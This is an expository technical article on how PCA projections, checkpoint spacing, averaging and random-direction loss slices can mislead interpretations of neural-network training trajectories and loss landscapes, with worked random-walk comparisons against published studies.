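The way SGD draws its batches can reduce the variation in flat directions further. In most training runs, each epoch uses every example exactly once, so the noise over an epoch adds up to roughly zero. *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2023) shows that, near a minimum, the weights have the same variance in all directions above a certain curvature. In flatter directions, the variance is proportional to the curvature, because the weights' slow movement partly cancels over an epoch. Measurements on a small image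 classifier with about 137,000 weights, taken over 20 epochs along the 5,000 directions of highest curvature, closely matched this prediction.

Some studies found the reverse of what Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein predict. In *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020), the leading principal components late in training were the sharpest directions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) summarizes this as an approximate law in which the variance along a component is proportional to flatness to the power −4, where flatness is the width of the valley along that component.

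Kühn and Rosenow attribute part of the inverse relation between variance and flatness, reported earlier by Feng and Tu, to the use of PCA on a finite stretch of training. The relation concerns windows of one epoch, but Kühn and Rosenow found that updates in flat directions stay correlated for about seven epochs. The relation is probably not just an artifact, though, because Gross, Raulf and Räth (2023), in *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, derived one like it for a two-layer linear network without relying on measured principal components.

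The answer also depends on how the drift is treated. Kühn and Rosenow studied a classifier whose weights were still moving steadily after it had reached 100% accuracy on its training data. They subtracted this movement before measuring the variances, whereas ordinary PCA would have left it in. They also warn that the drift changes over longer periods, which could make flat directions vary more than their theory predicts. So PC1 may be a flat direction, a steep one or the remaining drift, and we can't determine which from its share of the variance.

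### Two trained models beside a random walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these models with two real training runs. In the first, they trained a linear classifier for 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and it reached 29.1% accuracy. In the second, they trained ResNet-50-v2, a deep image classifier with about 25 million parameters, for 150,000 steps on the much larger ImageNet collection, and it reached 71.5%. They saved the parameters at every step during stretches at the beginning, middle and end of training (1,500 steps each for the ResNet), and at wider intervals over the whole run.

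The ResNet's parameters were first projected onto 30,000 random directions. This has little effect on the plot, because a random projection into that many dimensions changes squared distances between checkpoints by only about 1%, apart from rescaling them all by the same factor.

The linear model looked like a random walk for only part of its training. At first, its leading components explained more of the variance than a random walk's would, a sign of directed movement. By the middle, the eigenvalues after PC1 had flattened, as they do in an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process that has reached its shell. Towards the end, noise dominated the higher components.

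The ResNet stayed closer to a random walk. Its eigenvalues generally followed the random-walk pattern after PC1, and plots from the middle of training showed the arch and loops. PC1 held more variance than it would in a random walk, especially in the last stretch of training, and the ends of the arch turned slightly outwards. The drift calculation predicts both effects. The resemblance to a random walk weakened later in training.

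The ResNet was also trained with momentum, which carries a fraction γ of each step over into the next. Momentum doesn't change each component's share of the variance in an infinitely long walk, but in a short one it increases the shares of the leading components. With the ResNet's γ of 0.9842 and 1,500 steps, momentum raises PC1's share in a walk without drift from 61% to about 68%. A small excess in PC1 could therefore come from momentum, but the much larger excess at the end of the ResNet run points to real drift.

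Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein say the ResNet's training trajectory resembles a random walk with a large drift term. They judged the match largely by eye, from one run of each model. The match shows that a network can learn well while its PCA plot looks almost like a plot of noise.

### The length of the window

The drift's share of variance grows with the number of steps, so the same run can look random over a short stretch and directed over a longer one. If the drift is one hundredth the size of the noise, it accounts for 7% of the variance over 1,500 steps, and PC1's share is about 63%, barely above that of a pure random walk. Over 150,000 steps, the drift accounts for 88% of the variance, and PC1's share is 95%. The ResNet's path resembles a random walk over 1,500 steps, but it could still be strongly directed over the whole run.

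*Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* illustrates how much PCA results depend on the training window and on how the data are prepared. Without centring, PC1 accounts for 79% of the total squared displacement from the start of training. The paper takes this as evidence of a "backbone", a dominant direction of drift, but a pure random walk analysed in the same way gives 8/π², or about 81%. When the paper rescales every displacement to the same length, PC1 and PC2 account for 71% and 12%, compared with about 70% and 13% for a pure random walk with 50 checkpoints. The shares for the whole run are therefore not evidence of a backbone.

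Splitting the run is more informative. PC1 explained 60% of the variance in the first 4,000 steps and 81% in the remaining 6,000, and the two PC1 directions were about 71° apart. In a pure random walk they would have been almost exactly perpendicular, so some direction did persist across the two parts. The overlap was small, though, because the squared cosine of 71° is about 0.1, so each direction accounts for only a tenth of the other's squared length. The angle also doesn't show whether the run moved forwards or backwards along the shared direction. The paper's measurements of the updates show that movement along the overall PC1 reversed about halfway through training.

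### Checkpoint spacing moves the turning point

Researchers often save more checkpoints early in training, when the model changes quickly. One common choice is logarithmic spacing, in which each checkpoint comes a fixed percentage later than the one before. The spacing changes the plot even if the training run is the same.

For a pure random walk, the inner product of two checkpoints is the squared noise accumulated by the earlier one. The picture therefore depends on how much squared noise had accumulated by each checkpoint. If the steps have a constant size, equal amounts accumulate between evenly spaced checkpoints. Keeping only every tenth checkpoint then changes little, and the drift's share of variance still depends on the number of training steps, not the number of checkpoints.

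Logarithmic spacing has a larger effect. Suppose a random walk has 100 checkpoints between steps 100 and 100,000. PC2 turns around near step 50,000 if the checkpoints are evenly spaced and near step 25,000 if they are logarithmically spaced, although nothing distinctive happens in the walk at either time. The explained variance doesn't reveal this shift, since the first two components hold about 76% with even spacing and a little under 80% with logarithmic spacing.

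Shrinking steps distort the timing in the opposite direction, because most of the noise accumulates early and the later checkpoints crowd together. If the squared step size falls exponentially by a factor of 1,000 over a run with evenly spaced checkpoints, PC2 turns after only 20% of the steps. A falling learning rate can therefore move the bend even if what the network is learning doesn't change.

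Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tested the effect of shrinking steps with a linear model trained on artificial data. Its step size fell exponentially, and its projections looked very similar to those of a random walk whose steps shrank at the same rate. Projections of the CIFAR-10 and ResNet runs over all of training also resembled this kind of walk, with long tails left by the large early steps.

Checkpoint spacing also matters when PCA is applied to a network's outputs. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* that linearly and logarithmically spaced checkpoints gave "fairly different results".

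### Averaging checkpoints straightens the path

Averaging recent checkpoints often gives a better model than the latest checkpoint alone, because it cancels some of the noise. It also makes the path look much straighter under PCA.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extra-Merge*, trained language models with 124 million to 2 billion parameters and replaced each checkpoint with the average of the latest eight, which were 500 steps apart. When they applied PCA to five consecutive averages, PC1 accounted for more than 94% of the variance in every model, while the variance of the raw checkpoints was spread much more evenly across components. With 16 averages, PC1 still accounted for more than 80%. They concluded that averaging reveals a stable, nearly one-dimensional path.

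They considered whether averaging alone could produce this result, but rejected the idea. They argued that averaging a random walk that is equally noisy in every direction would shrink the cloud of points but leave it spherical. This is wrong because a random walk is not spherical under PCA even without averaging, and averaging stretches it further. Consecutive averages share seven of their eight checkpoints. In a random walk, the change from one average to the next is one eighth of the sum of eight steps, and the following change shares seven of those steps. The angle between the two changes therefore has a cosine of 7/8, so it is about 29°, compared with 90° between raw steps.

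The resulting shares for a pure high-dimensional walk are close to the reported ones.

| Path | PC1's share, 5 points | PC1's share, 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| Pure walk, raw checkpoints | 65.5% | 61% |
| Pure walk, averages of 8 checkpoints | 96% | 84% |
| Language models, averages of 8 checkpoints (Zhou and colleagues) | more than 94% | more than 80% |

The measurements rule out one simple explanation, that the checkpoints bounced around a fixed centre, each independent of the last. Averaging such checkpoints in overlapping groups of eight turns them into a random walk, and PC1 would then explain 65.5% of the variance across five averages. Reaching 94% requires movement that persists over several checkpoints. That movement could be a drift or a random walk in flat directions. If the loss has both steep and flat directions, noise would scatter the raw checkpoints by bouncing them along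 the steep directions, while the averages would form a straight line.

Zhou and colleagues also prove a theorem about the direction of PC1. They model the loss as a valley with steep walls and a river along its floor, which is the flattest direction. The weights drift steadily along the river, and all the noise acts across it. Averaging the weights reduces the noise. If the variance from drift exceeds the remaining noise variance in every other direction, PC1 of the averaged weights points along the river.

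The theorem follows from its assumptions, but these allow no noise along the river and so exclude the alternative explanation. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derive much the same prediction from nearly opposite assumptions, with equal noise in every direction and no drift. A flat PC1 is therefore not evidence for the river model over theirs.

The changes in loss are better evidence, because noise alone would not make the loss fall steadily in the direction of travel. Zhou and colleagues found that the loss on the straight line between two neighbouring raw checkpoints was lower in the middle than at either end, as expected if the run was bouncing between the valley walls. Between neighbouring averages, the loss fell steadily from the earlier average to the later one.

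Extra-Merge continues past the latest average along PC1 for as long as the validation loss improves. It reached a lower loss than plain averaging in models from both families tested, GPT-2 and LLaMA. The loss was therefore still falling along PC1 beyond the points used to find it, which is evidence that PC1 was a real direction of descent in these runs.

The benchmark results are weaker evidence. On the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, Extra-Merge raised the average score on four reasoning tests from 57.07% for plain averaging to 57.47%. Zhou and colleagues used the same score to decide how far to extrapolate, which favours their method. The settings they report for this experiment are also inconsistent, because four consecutive averages of ten checkpoints require 13 checkpoints and they list only 11.

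## What random directions show and hide

PCA fits its plane to the run, so it can make a random walk look orderly. Random directions avoid this bias because the researcher draws them without looking at the run. Researchers use them to project a training path and to plot a slice of the loss around a trained network. The projection hides almost all of the path's movement, and the slice shows roughly the average curvature, which can make a saddle look like a minimum.

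### Paths on random directions

Projecting a displacement x in d dimensions, such as the difference between two checkpoints, onto a random direction keeps 1/d of its squared length on average. To see why, we can turn the axes so that x lies along one of them. The fraction kept is then the square of one coordinate of u, a vector of length one in the random direction. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. Projecting onto two perpendicular random directions keeps 2/d on average. For a network with a million parameters, that is two millionths of the squared length, or about 1/700 of the length.

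When Li and colleagues projected an SGD run onto two random directions, the little motion that remained looked like a random walk. They also plotted a run with one axis pointing from the initial to the final parameters and one random axis. The path looked straight because the random axis captured almost no variation, and they call this misleading. Yet they took the large difference in variation between the two axes as a sign that training trajectories are low-dimensional. A long random walk in d dimensions, where d is large, also produces a large difference, because the line from its start to its end captures half of the variance and a random direction captures only 1/d.

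Projecting onto two random directions shrinks some displacements much more than others. Enlarging the plot corrects the overall shrinkage but not these differences. The share of a displacement's squared length that survives the projection has a standard deviation as large as its mean. About one displacement in ten keeps less than a tenth of the average share, and another one in ten keeps more than 2.3 times the average. If the run's drift is nearly perpendicular to the plane, the enlarged plot shows mostly noise.

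A random walk projected onto random directions is still a random walk, because the projected steps remain independent and average to zero. The plot is therefore an irregular two-dimensional path with no arch or Lissajous figure.

Loss contours on a random plane also show little about the run. Suppose a million-parameter network ends training a distance of 100 from where it started, and the plane passes through its final checkpoint. The first checkpoint then typically appears about 0.14 from the final one, where the contours show roughly the final loss. The projection discards nearly all of the displacement between the two checkpoints.

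Projected distances become more accurate with more random directions. With k directions, the relative standard deviation of a squared distance is about √(2/k), which is 100% for two directions, 14% for 100 and 0.8% for the 30,000 that Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein used on their ResNet. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma extends this to all the distances in a set of points. The number of directions it requires grows with the logarithm of the number of points and does not depend on the number of parameters. For 1,000 checkpoints, about 6,000 directions are enough to keep every squared distance within 10% of its true value.

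Numerical analysts use the same principle in sketching, which multiplies a huge matrix by a much smaller random one. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa, 2026) explains that a suitable random matrix almost certainly overlaps with the important directions, even if nobody knows what they are. So the problem with random path plots is that they use only two directions.

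### The average curvature of a slice

For a slice, the question is how the loss curves around a trained network. Near a point where the gradient is zero, moving a distance α along u changes the loss by about ½α²uᵀHu. In coordinates along the eigenvectors of the Hessian,

uᵀHu = h₁u₁² + h₂u₂² + … + h_d u_d²,

where the h's are the eigenvalues. This is a weighted average of all the curvatures, because the weights uᵢ² add up to 1. Each weight averages 1/d, so the mean curvature along a random direction is

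tr(H)/d,

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the eigenvalues. *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions* (2024) gives a one-line proof that needs only uncorrelated coordinates with mean zero and variance 1/d.

For the variance we also need the averages of products of weights. If u is equally likely to point anywhere, uᵢ⁴ averages 3/(d(d + 2)), and uᵢ²uⱼ² averages 1/(d(d + 2)) for two different coordinates. Squaring the sum, averaging it and subtracting the squared mean gives

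variance = 2/(d + 2) × [tr(H²)/d − (tr(H)/d)²].

Mathur, Moka and Botev (2021) give an equivalent formula in *Variance Reduction for Matrix Computations with Applications to Gaussian Processes*, where the aim is to estimate traces. The bracketed term is the variance of the eigenvalues. In a million dimensions, the standard deviation of the curvature along random directions is therefore only about 1/700 of the standard deviation of the eigenvalues.

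Suppose that a network with a million parameters has 1,000 directions with curvature −1 and 999,000 with curvature +0.01. The trace of the Hessian is −1,000 + 9,990 = 8,990, so the mean curvature along a random direction is 0.0090, with a standard deviation of 0.000045. Zero is about 200 standard deviations below the mean, so the chance that a random direction curves downwards is less than one in 10^1,400. A random slice will therefore show a bowl, even after practically any number of repeats. Moving along one of the 1,000 directions with negative curvature lowers the loss by about 110 times as much as moving the same distance in the slice raises it.

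Very different landscapes can have the same average.

| Curvatures in a million dimensions | Mean along a random direction | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.009 everywhere | 0.0090 | 0 | 0.009 and 0.009 |
| −1 in 1,000 directions, 0.01 in the rest | 0.0090 | 0.000045 | −1 and 0.01 |
| 1,000 in nine directions, 0 in the rest | 0.0090 | 0.0042 | 0 and 1,000 |

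The last network is fragile. Moving 0.1 along one of its nine steep directions raises the loss by 5, while moving the same distance in a random direction raises it by about 0.000045. Its random slices differ noticeably in curvature because only nine directions contribute to the average, but no slice has a curvature close to 1,000.

Li and colleagues point out that a random slice can prove that a loss is non-convex, but not that it is convex. The slice's curvature in any direction is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so if the slice curves downwards somewhere, the Hessian there must have a negative eigenvalue. If it curves upwards, that shows only that the positive eigenvalues outweigh any negative ones.

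### Saddles in toy losses and image classifiers

In *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, Böttcher and Wheeler (2022) tested random planes on saddles with known curvatures. Their random directions have squared lengths of about d instead of 1, so the average curvature along them is tr(H) rather than tr(H)/d, which has the same sign.

Böttcher and Wheeler's first saddle had equal numbers of directions with curvature +1 and −1. Most random planes showed it correctly. They estimated that about 25% would not, but they multiplied the probabilities for the plane's two principal curvatures as if these were independent. The two are dependent because one is defined as the larger, and the exact chance in many dimensions is 1 − 1/√2, or about 29%. Averaging the planes' Hessians before computing the curvatures made the saddle look flat, whereas computing each plane's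 curvatures first preserved the opposite signs.

Random planes rarely showed the saddle when the numbers of directions curving up and down were unequal. With 1,000 eigenvector directions curving up and 800 (44%) curving down, only about 0.5% of 10,000 random planes showed a saddle. With 800 up and 200 down, the chance of seeing one was negligible.

Böttcher and Wheeler also dispute Li and colleagues' claim that the curvatures in a random plot are weighted averages of the full curvatures. They argue that the plot averages the entries of the Hessian instead. Both descriptions are correct, because the entries and the eigenvalues describe the same matrix in different coordinates. The plot's two principal curvatures are the curvatures along two directions in the plane, so the weighted-average formula applies to them too.

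For real networks, Böttcher and Wheeler proposed plotting the directions of highest and lowest curvature. The Hessian H of their ResNet-56, an image classifier with 855,770 parameters, has about 732 billion entries, but finding these directions does not require storing it, because one can compute the product Hv for any vector v by differentiating the gradient's inner product with v. Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by H turns it towards the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value, because the random vector almost certainly has some component along that eigenvector. Böttcher and Wheeler used a faster, related method to find the eigenvalue at one end of the spectrum, then subtracted that eigenvalue from all the eigenvalues and repeated the search to find the other end.

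They applied this to ResNet-56 and to DenseNet-121, a classifier with about 7 million parameters, both trained on CIFAR-10. The lowest and highest curvatures were −16.4 and 5,007.9 for the ResNet and −109.1 and 1,937.5 for the DenseNet. In random planes, both networks appeared to be at a minimum, but planes through the directions of lowest and highest curvature showed saddles. In the DenseNet, moving about 0.2 along the downward direction lowered the training loss more than tenfold.

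However, the test loss at that point was large, so the random plane had hidden a closer fit to the training images rather than a better classifier. The measured curvature also holds only near the point where it was measured. If it stayed at −109.1 over the whole distance of 0.2, the loss would fall by about 2.2, which is nearly the full loss of a classifier that guesses at random among ten classes.

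Li and colleagues had already looked for hidden non-convexity by computing the lowest and highest eigenvalues across their plots. In regions that looked convex, the negative eigenvalues were small compared with the positive ones, and for their DenseNet they stayed below 1% of the positive ones over a large area. This is much better evidence for their plots than the smooth contours are. But the downward direction can matter even when this ratio is small. In Böttcher and Wheeler's DenseNet, the ratio was only 5.6%, and following that direction still changed the loss greatly.

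Planes along Hessian eigenvectors have the opposite bias, because they show the extremes of curvature. A plane through the directions of lowest and highest curvature shows a saddle even if only one direction in a million curves downwards. *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) also recommends Hessian directions for finding saddles, but the choice of eigenvectors matters. *Evaluating Loss Landscapes from a Topology Perspective* (2024) uses the top two eigenvectors, because the loss varies most along them. If both curve upwards, the plane shows a steep bowl and again misses any downward directions.

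Random slices are useful for measuring average curvature. Böttcher and Wheeler fitted parabolas to the loss along random lines through toy saddles whose Hessians had traces of 0 and 600. Averaging the fits gave estimates that approached these traces about as quickly as Hutchinson's method did. Hutchinson's method is the standard estimator and requires Hessian-vector products.

### Filter normalization

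A second problem is that random slices depend on the scale of the weights. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output the same. But a perturbation of fixed size now has a much larger effect on the layer whose weights were divided by 10.

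A network with two positive weights, w₁ and w₂, shows the effect. Its output is w₁w₂ for an input of 1. If the desired output is 1, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function and zero loss. The trace of the Hessian at either solution is w₁² + w₂². The average curvature along a random direction is half the trace, which is 1 for the first setting and about 50 for the second.

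Li and colleagues introduced filter normalization to remove this difference. A filter is the group of weights that produces one feature or one neuron's output. They draw a random direction and rescale its part for each filter to have the same length as the filter itself:

dᵢⱼ → (dᵢⱼ/‖dᵢⱼ‖) ‖θᵢⱼ‖,

where θᵢⱼ is filter j of layer i and dᵢⱼ is the matching part of the direction. In the toy network, each weight is its own filter. Normalized directions are therefore (±w₁, ±w₂), and the curvature along them is 4 or 0, depending on the signs, for both settings.

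The scaling problem also occurs in practice. Li and colleagues trained a nine-layer classifier with batches of 128 and 8,192 images and plotted the loss on the line between the two solutions. Without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, the small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one looked sharp. With weight decay, the order reversed, although the small-batch solution did better on test images both times. They traced the reversal to the size of the weights, which weight decay shrinks more in small-batch training because there are more updates per epoch. With filter normalization, the two solutions differed much less in sharpness.

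Normalization changes how much each filter contributes, but the direction within each filter is still random. The average curvature becomes

Σ ‖θ_f‖² tr(H_f)/d_f,

where the sum runs over the filters, and H_f is the part of the Hessian belonging to filter f, which has d_f weights. This is still an average, so strong negative curvature in a few directions can disappear in it as before. Böttcher and Wheeler filter-normalized their random directions for ResNet-56, and the saddle still looked like a minimum.

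Moustafa and colleagues rescale the random directions to match the length of larger parts of the network, such as a whole weight matrix. Li and colleagues had found normalizing by layer less reliable than normalizing by filter. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) reports that even filter normalization does not prevent losses from exploding in some networks, because it controls the size of the weight changes but not the resulting changes in the layers' outputs.

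In their best-known plots, Li and colleagues use filter normalization to study skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it to a later layer. Without skip connections, a 20-layer network had a mostly convex slice, while 56-layer and 110-layer networks had chaotic ones. With them, the innermost contours of the 20-layer and 110-layer networks were almost identical. The chaotic slices are good evidence of non-convexity, since any downward curvature in a slice is also present in the full loss. They are also consistent with SGD's failure to train a 156-layer network without skip connections. The smooth slices are weaker evidence of convexity and depend on the eigenvalue check.

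### Round bowls in physics-informed networks

A more recent study shows both the value and the limits of random planes. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard trained networks with 480 and 775 parameters on two problems, a one-dimensional equation and the twisting of an elastic disc. For each problem they used two losses, one based on physical energy and the other on the squared error in the equation. They plotted the loss on nine random planes around the initial parameters and nine around the solution. Saddles appeared near the initial parameters, but near the solution the loss looked smooth, convex and well-conditioned (curving about equally in all directions). They limited this conclusion to random planes, but also presented it as challenging the common view that loss landscapes are noisy and ill-conditioned.

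Their Hessians support the part of the claim about convexity. In the one-dimensional problem, the most negative eigenvalue had a magnitude between about 10 and 100 at the start of training and shrank almost to zero by the end. The energy loss for the disc followed the same pattern. This is much stronger evidence than nine similar bowl-shaped plots, which could all have missed the same directions of downward curvature.

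The same Hessians are inconsistent with the claim that the loss is well-conditioned. Nearly all the eigenvalues were close to zero and a few were large, so the landscape was steep in a few directions and almost flat in the rest. Random planes hide this because both axes average over the same mixture of steep and flat directions, so their curvatures are similar and the contours look rounder.

Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard found the flat directions when they chose an axis deliberately. Their networks formed the solution by combining functions, some of which were redundant, so certain changes to the final weights cancelled out. When they plotted the loss on a plane with one such change as an axis and a random direction as the other, they saw a straight trench instead of a bowl. In another test, they took 500 steps from the solution, each along the flattest direction at that point. They ended up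 about 20 units away, two and a half times the length of the parameter vector, and the loss changed by less than one billionth.

How the loss is calculated can also change a slice. When the one-dimensional losses were estimated from 100 random points, drawn afresh for each position in the plot, noise hid the bowl in the energy loss, but the bowl in the squared-error loss was still visible. The energy estimate had a variance about 100,000 times larger, so the roughness came from the sampling and not from the underlying loss.

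### A basin becomes an arch

In *Visualizing Critic Match Loss Landscapes for Interpretation of Online Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and Gill (2026) tested whether their conclusions depended on the choice of projection. They studied critics, networks that estimate the future cost of an action, in two reinforcement-learning systems. One system learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, while the other failed to control the orientation of a spacecraft. Liu and colleagues plotted each critic's loss on a PCA plane and then on a plane through two random perpendicular directions.

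On the random plane, the cart-pole surface was still a single tilted slope, though less steep. The spacecraft surface had two peaks and two bowls on the PCA plane, where the path ended in one of the bowls, but on the random plane it was a shallow arch, and the path circled near the top before settling. Liu and colleagues concluded that their interpretation did not depend on the projection. They read both cart-pole plots as showing a clear route downhill for the critic, and both spacecraft plots as showing a difficult, skewed landscape with little descent, consistent with the failed training.

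The cart-pole comparison supports them, because the slope was present in both planes. For the spacecraft, "difficult" could describe either a basin or an arch, which curve in opposite directions. The evidence that training failed came from the control results, which Liu and colleagues already had. They measured sharpness and basin area only in the PCA plane, where the failed critic had the larger basin area, 20.6 compared with 3.5. They warn that this does not mean the critic's solution was robust.

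According to the paper's equations, these critics have only about 36 and 100 weights, so a random plane keeps on average 5.6% and 2% of their squared movement, far more than it would for a large network. Even so, a typical random plane misses about 98% of the spacecraft critic's squared movement. The contours under the critic's looping path are therefore a poor guide to the losses along the run, and the loop is weak evidence that the critic had no path to lower loss.

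Liu and colleagues also tried only one random pair for each system. With 100 weights, the standard deviation of the curvature along random directions is about 14% of the spread of the eigenvalues, so another pair could have produced a different surface. The arch and the peaks on the PCA plane show that some directions curve downwards in the full space, but the bowls are not enough to conclude that the critic was near a minimum.

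## Does training happen in a few dimensions?

Researchers who call training low-dimensional may mean that a few principal components explain the path, that the gradient lies in the few directions of highest curvature, that the change to each weight matrix has low rank, or that training still works when the weights can move only along a few chosen directions. One of these claims can be true of a network while the others are false. Each also needs different evidence, because the result expected by chance is different for each.

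| Claim | What chance gives | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A few components explain the path | PC1 holds 61% of the variance of a long random walk | A larger share than a random walk gives, or a successful forecast of later checkpoints |
| The gradient lies in the k sharpest of d directions | A share of k/d | A measured share far above k/d; to show that learning happens there, a run that uses only those directions |
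| The change to a weight matrix has low rank | In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of noise, the largest rank-1 part holds 0.1% of the squared size | Performance that survives when the rest of the change is removed |
| Training works inside a small subspace | A random subspace of the same size may also work | A run confined to the subspace, compared with runs in random subspaces |

In a random walk, for instance, PC1 explains most of the variance, but the change to each weight matrix has independent random entries, so it is far from low rank.

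### Gradients in the sharpest directions

*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) gives the best-known version of the idea. A network that sorts inputs into k classes usually has about k Hessian eigenvalues that are much larger than the rest. The paper measured the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along the k corresponding eigenvectors, ‖g_top‖²/‖g‖², for a small network trained on handwritten digits and two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The share started small but soon rose close to 100%. The digit network has about 90,000 weights, so ten random directions would hold about 0.01% of the squared length.

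The subspace spanned by the top ten directions also changed little after about the first 100 steps, while the subspace spanned by the next ten kept changing. This stability matters to the argument because, if the top subspace changed at every step, updates within it could still move the network in any direction over many steps.

To first order, a gradient step of −ηg changes the loss by −η‖g‖². If nearly all of g lies in the top directions, a step along g_top alone should lower the loss almost as much. Gur-Ari and colleagues cautiously concluded that learning may happen in a tiny, slowly changing subspace.

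But the gradient would be larger along steep directions even if most of the learning remained to be done in other directions. Suppose a network with a million weights is equally far from a minimum along every eigenvector, and the curvature is 100 in ten directions and 0.01 in the others. The gradient along each direction is the curvature times the distance. The ten steep directions therefore account for 99.9% of the gradient's squared length, but only 9% of the excess loss and 0.001% of the squared distance to the minimum.

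### Removing part of each update

If the argument is right, a network should keep learning when it moves only in the top directions. Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested this on three networks trained on 5,000 digits, 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. They ran ordinary SGD until more than 95% of the gradient's length lay in the top k directions, which they call the dominant subspace. From there they compared ordinary SGD with two altered versions. Dom-SGD keeps only the part of each update in the dominant subspace, while Bulk-SGD keeps only the rest, known as the bulk.

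The training loss stopped falling under Dom-SGD, and over a long run it even rose slowly. Bulk-SGD reduced the loss as well as ordinary SGD did, even though it left out most of each update. Song and colleagues recomputed the subspace at every step, so an outdated subspace cannot explain Dom-SGD's failure. At the switch, training accuracy was about 53% for the CIFAR-10 network and about 69% for the text network, so the networks had not finished learning.

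They explain the result with a loss that has two parameters, L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²). Each SGD step follows the gradient of either L + 100xy or L − 100xy, chosen at random. With a learning rate of 0.0001, x soon falls close to zero, and the rest of training is a slow descent along y. This randomness keeps pushing x slightly away from zero, and the curvature along x is so high that even a tiny displacement makes the x component dominate the gradient. At the point (0.01, 0.5), the gradient of L is (10, 0.5), which points almost directly along x.

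The first-order argument fails here because it ignores what noise does in a curved direction. Along a single direction with curvature h, gradient G and noise variance s², a step lowers the expected loss only if

η < (2/h) · G²/(G² + s²).

*Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives step-size conditions of this kind for the dominant and bulk parts of the update. In the two-parameter example, when y is 0.5, x fluctuates by about 0.011, and the step-size limit along x is 0.0001, equal to the learning rate. On average, the pull towards x = 0 lowers the loss by 0.0125 per step, and the noise raises it by the same amount. The limit along y is about 0.3, so steps along y make steady progress. Dom-SGD loses that progress because it keeps only the movement along x.

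If noise causes the alignment, removing the noise should end it. When Song and colleagues switched the digit network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the examples at every step, the dominant share of the gradient quickly fell to almost zero. It returned when they switched back. Yet the two methods follow nearly the same path from the same starting point. At large learning rates, the alignment appears even without batch noise because the path bounces between the steep walls of a valley. The dominant part of the update did not lower the loss in that case either.

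The steep directions still matter for stability. *BSFA* (2025) scales the two parts of the update separately. Smaller steps in the dominant subspace made training smoother, while the size of the bulk steps largely determined its speed. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), networks trained with Bulk-SGD from the start often matched or beat the accuracy of those trained with ordinary SGD, but frequently diverged at larger learning rates. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same roles for the dominant and bulk directions when several computers train separate copies of a network and periodically average them.

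These experiments don't show that learning needs many dimensions. The bulk contains all but k of the network's directions, and the useful movement could lie along just one of them. This happens in the two-parameter example, where the path runs along y after the first few steps. PC1 is therefore almost exactly y, while the gradient points almost exactly along x. The PCA claim and the gradient claim would both look true of this run, but they would refer to perpendicular directions.

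### Training inside a chosen subspace

A more direct test is to choose a subspace in advance and train only inside it. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) does this by writing the weights as θ₀ + Pz, where θ₀ is the random starting point and the columns of P are the n allowed directions. SGD then adjusts only the n numbers in z.

The directions come from the training Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final parameters with respect to the initial ones. It describes how a small change to the initial parameters affects the final ones. Training succeeded when restricted to about 300 directions in which such changes shrink, or to about 1,000 in which they grow, but it needed about 4,000 of the directions in which they stay almost the same. The paper calls this last group "the bulk". Song and colleagues use the same term for a different set of directions,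 defined through the Hessian, so the two results do not conflict.

Choosing directions this way requires a completed training run, so the experiment shows that a few hundred directions are enough, but not that someone could have identified them beforehand. Random directions can be chosen without training first, and Chunyuan Li and colleagues used them in 2018 to measure how many dimensions a task requires.

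Successful training in a random subspace is mainly evidence that good solutions are plentiful. In three dimensions, a random line through the starting point will almost certainly miss a particular point or curve, but it will usually hit a particular plane. Similarly, a random subspace of 1,000 dimensions is likely to contain a solution only if the solutions form a very large set, with at most about 1,000 fewer dimensions than the whole parameter space. Ordinary training may leave the subspace at the first step and reach a different part of that set.

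### Shared paths in prediction space

Networks with different architectures can follow the same path in their predictions, though not in their weights, because their parameter spaces differ. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023), Mao and colleagues described each checkpoint by the probabilities it assigned to every class for every training image. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with nine free probabilities each, so this space has 450,000 dimensions. They analysed many training runs with InPCA, a relative of PCA that starts from a table of distances between predictions, and found that the runs stayed close to one low-dimensional surface.

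This result is partly due to the runs starting and ending near the same points. An untrained classifier starts near "ignorance", where every class has equal probability, and a successful one ends near "truth", where the correct class has probability 1. Successful runs therefore share the direction from ignorance to truth, whatever path each one takes.

Mao and colleagues also rebuilt their three-dimensional picture from four points, which represent this line and the directions of travel near its two ends. A good match would be unsurprising for a single run, because a start, an end and a direction at each determine a cubic curve, and a cubic curve approximates any gently bending path well.

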